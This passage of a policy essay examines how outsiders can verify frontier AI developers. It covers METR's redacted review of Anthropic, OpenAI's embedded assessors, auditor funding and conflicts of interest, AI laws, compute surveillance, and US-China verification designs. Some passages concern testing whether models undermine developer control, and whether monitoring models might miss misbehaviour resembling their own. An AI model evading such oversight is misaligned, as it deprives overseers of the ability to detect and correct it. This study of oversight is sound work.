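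Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

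Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders need to see the evidence because the science is too young for them to rely on an evaluator's judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Her argument is strong for questions such as how much AI speeds up research, where METR itself was unsure how to interpret the data. It is weaker for questions such as whether a training run passed 10^26 FLOP, because an auditor can answer yes or no once the parties have agreed on how to count, and the public loses much less by not seeing the logs.

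### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms at length, and the table combines them with the assessors' announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | How it reaches training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes to training |
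| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors that should catch it | Samples of checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception | Mainly through the tests OpenAI uses after pre-training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Analysis of the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

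The work has been short-term so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review.

These assessments reach further into training than an ordinary test before release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources OpenAI lists are checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and talks with staff. The list doesn't mention accounts of how OpenAI uses its compute, so METR may learn a great deal about the largest reinforcement learning run without being able to tell whether OpenAI has another run elsewhere.

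Critics think the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

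Apollo Research can publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can therefore publish a critical report, but a reporter or a court could produce a stronger one from the same interviews.

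Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, citing its rules on sensitive information. Two believe it dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may become more cautious, and an evaluator would have trouble noticing what they no longer mention.

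Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but doubts that all four count as independent oversight. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Paying for independence

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But its inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR used the credits to analyse the transcripts with a model from the same family as the attackers.

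The credits look like a weak inducement, since METR can't pay salaries with them and it published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. METR's dependence on the credits is a bigger problem. Their value falls within Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit, so a small non-profit would struggle to buy the same analysis itself. OpenAI could have supplied fewer credits and so limited how many transcripts METR examined.

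If METR used an OpenAI model to review OpenAI's transcripts, the model might overlook misbehaviour that resembles its own, and METR would need to check a sample by hand to find out. Using a rival company's model would mean sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open model run inside a cleanroom would avoid both problems, provided it could review the transcripts well enough.

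Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator raises a more familiar conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. An evaluator that does could lose that business, as well as its evaluation fee, if it reports an unwelcome finding.

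Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned millions from consulting for Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. Ten million dollars would cover 25 bills the size of METR's. Assessors would also rotate between companies so that no assessor came to depend on one company.

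A fund would take payment out of the developer's control, but the developer could still refuse an assessor it disliked or delay handing over its logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors treat an unexplained refusal as a reason to doubt the company's claims, as financial auditors do. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

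### What laws and voluntary commitments reach

Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, developers agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

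California's legislature passed SB 813 at the end of August 2026. It requires a state agency to certify, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that can test frontier models. Certification would establish who is qualified, but testing a model doesn't involve checking a developer's compute. Illinois' SB 315 requires audits of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. These audits cover training only as far as the framework does, so they would check little if the developer had made few commitments.

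Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal proposal that would go further, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, would license auditors and have a budget of $100 million a year. The auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed them.

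The draft did not require developers to obey their auditors, although an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Transformer, it might not get far, because House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were sceptical.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that covers models a company uses only internally. Developers would have to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The government would learn about dangers inside a company from these reports, but it would still have to rely on the company to disclose which models existed.

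The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's documents. If they aren't enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026.

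Developers must record the compute used to train the model in the documents they keep for the Commission. The Commission can therefore obtain a declared total, which is more than the American measures provide for. To verify the total, it would still need logs, meter readings or a cloud provider's records.

| Arrangement | Reach into training | Access to compute records |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 review of Anthropic | Yes | Yes, but the public can't see most of the key evidence |
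| OpenAI's assessors | Yes, for selected runs and models | Not among the resources OpenAI lists |
| White House accord | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| California's SB 813 | Centred on testing models | No general access through model tests |
| Illinois' SB 315 | As far as the developer's own framework goes | Only where the framework makes them relevant |
| EU AI Act | Yes, through documents and possible access to source code | Declared totals, on request |
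| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, where it bears on catastrophic risk | Depends on what the auditor can demand |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Risks and incidents from internal models | Not among these reporting duties |

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Compute controls require records of who owns powerful hardware and what they do with it, and some people see this as the start of a surveillance state. The dispute sharpened over Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the plan's rules. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the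 code they claim to run.

The essay compares these rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register, keep records and accept inspections, which is a nuisance but hasn't turned the country into a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them. The essay's guess is that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year.

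Ordinary computers would be exempt. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer devices were on track to double, governments might have to limit sales of devices that can train AI or have manufacturers redesign the chips. The essay also concedes that Plan A's ban after 2030 on training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would be a real loss of freedom.

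The comparison with medicines is a good answer to the fear that inspectors would search people's laptops, but it doesn't do much to address the fear of concentrated power. Health regulators can't shut every pharmacy at once with a switch, while Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips in registered data centres. A government could misuse that power against a company it disliked, and a few approved companies could benefit if the rules kept competitors out.

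Usage logs also put privacy at greater risk than chip registers do. Dean and Larsen's database would contain many customers' chatbot transcripts. An official with full access could read what people had asked about their health or politics, including people a chip register would not cover because they own no AI chips. Auditors can avoid most of this risk by working with token counts and leaving the transcripts in a cleanroom, where a program runs agreed queries on them.

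Transformer reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball criticised an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. He feared that it laid the groundwork for licensing AI models, and objected that the government had classified the details of how the system would work. Ball also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, which calls for private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments. Private auditors would spread power more widely, but they would still need a public authority to enforce their findings.

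Laws could limit what officials may use the records for, require a court order before any shutdown, and make the powers expire unless legislators renew them. High compute thresholds would spare small developers the cost of audits. But some safeguards make verification worse. For example, deleting traffic records after a year would protect customers but rule out the later rechecks in Cankaya's design.

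### Why assurance exposes secrets

When the verifier is another state, the developer's trade secrets also become national secrets. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven.

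Neither number came from a scientific calculation. If seismographs recorded 100 suspicious tremors in a year and one of them was a bomb, three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. Inspectors could improve the odds by choosing the most suspicious sites, but they would still be far from certain to find the bomb. Each extra visit also gave them another opportunity to spy. The governments were arguing over how much uncertainty and exposure each would accept. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

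The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. Inspections that reassure one side can also show it the other side's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. A missile silo is easier because it is large, stays in one place and has few other uses. A fermenter is harder to inspect, since it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to any weapon.

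An AI data centre falls somewhere between the two. It is large and uses a lot of power, but one cluster may serve customers, scientists and a military programme. To check that a declared run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected and how busy they were. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

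Reporting only totals can still reveal secrets. If a cluster's reported chip-hours rise sharply in March and fall in May, a rival can guess that a large run has just ended. Satellite images, job advertisements and power records would sharpen the guess, and better AI would extract more from the same data years later. War on the Rocks therefore argues that progress in one part of verification can make another part worse. Tools that are better at spotting a forbidden run are also better at finding secrets in innocent records, so the inspected side may share less data.

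The article proposes requiring "filterability", which means that the inspected state can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and that the system separates the answer about compliance from everything else. Cankaya's sealed evaluation stage and the strict output limits of a cleanroom are attempts at this. Whether such a filter can work against a state remains conjecture, according to War on the Rocks. A filter also can't hide the answer itself, and even a message as short as "China started a run above the threshold today" may reveal what China most wants to keep secret.

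### Proposals for the United States and China

War on the Rocks examines an agreement under which both countries would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow the runs. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that offers a third design, alongside this one and Plan A.

| | Declared runs | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
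| Aim | Early warning, while development continues | Joint regulation that neither side can secretly abandon | Stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe |
| Limit on training | None, if the state declares the run and allows monitoring | Developers disclose the size of runs and prove what code they use | No runs above 10^24 FLOP |
| Operator | A jointly governed technical secretariat | National registration and inspection, with both governments able to halt chips | A coalition led by the United States and China |
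| Main evidence | Tamper-evident records compared with chip inventories, plus access after suspicious findings | Registers, inspections and proof of the code | Chip tracking and checks on how chips are used |

The plan for declared runs is the least demanding. National laws would require developers and cloud providers to keep the records, and the secretariat would receive only narrowly specified reports. If these didn't match the chip inventories, the secretariat could request access to a site under agreed restrictions. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

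At 40% utilisation, a million H100s working together could in theory complete a 10^26 FLOP run in less than three days. A fortnightly report might arrive after the run was over, too late for a system meant to give warning. Runs therefore have to be declared before they start, and the monitors have to notice quickly if one isn't.

MIRI's much lower limit makes this harder, because the same million chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 41 minutes. The draft's 16-H100 limit for monitoring would also give the inspectorate a vast number of small sites to monitor. But a prohibited run would be much smaller than today's frontier runs, so a few missed violations might do less damage than under a high limit.

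Plan A relies on enforcement rather than warning. If either government can halt the chips, neither has to wait for the other to punish a violation. But this would also let each government disrupt the other's economy, and perhaps its armed forces if military work ran on the same chips.

All three proposals need both governments to want an agreement. War on the Rocks assumes this for the sake of argument and admits that the leading country may not want one. If a small lead in AI could become permanent, early warning would mostly help the country that was behind. Early warning is more attractive when each side doubts it can stay ahead and fears an expensive scramble after a surprise.

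The inspectorate would also need staff whom both sides accepted. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits might eventually serve an agreement between the United States and China. They imagine several independently selected teams, possibly from different countries and with security clearances, that could visit sites at short notice. Nobody has tried this, even with a single developer.

The United States and China have only just begun talks on advanced AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. A government can use such a channel to report an accident or ask about a suspicious one without admitting inspectors, so the channel is easier to agree on than any of the three proposals. But each government still has to decide whether to believe the other.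 Fist and colleagues recommend speeding up work on verification technology now, so that governments that don't trust each other would have something to rely on if they later wanted a stronger agreement.
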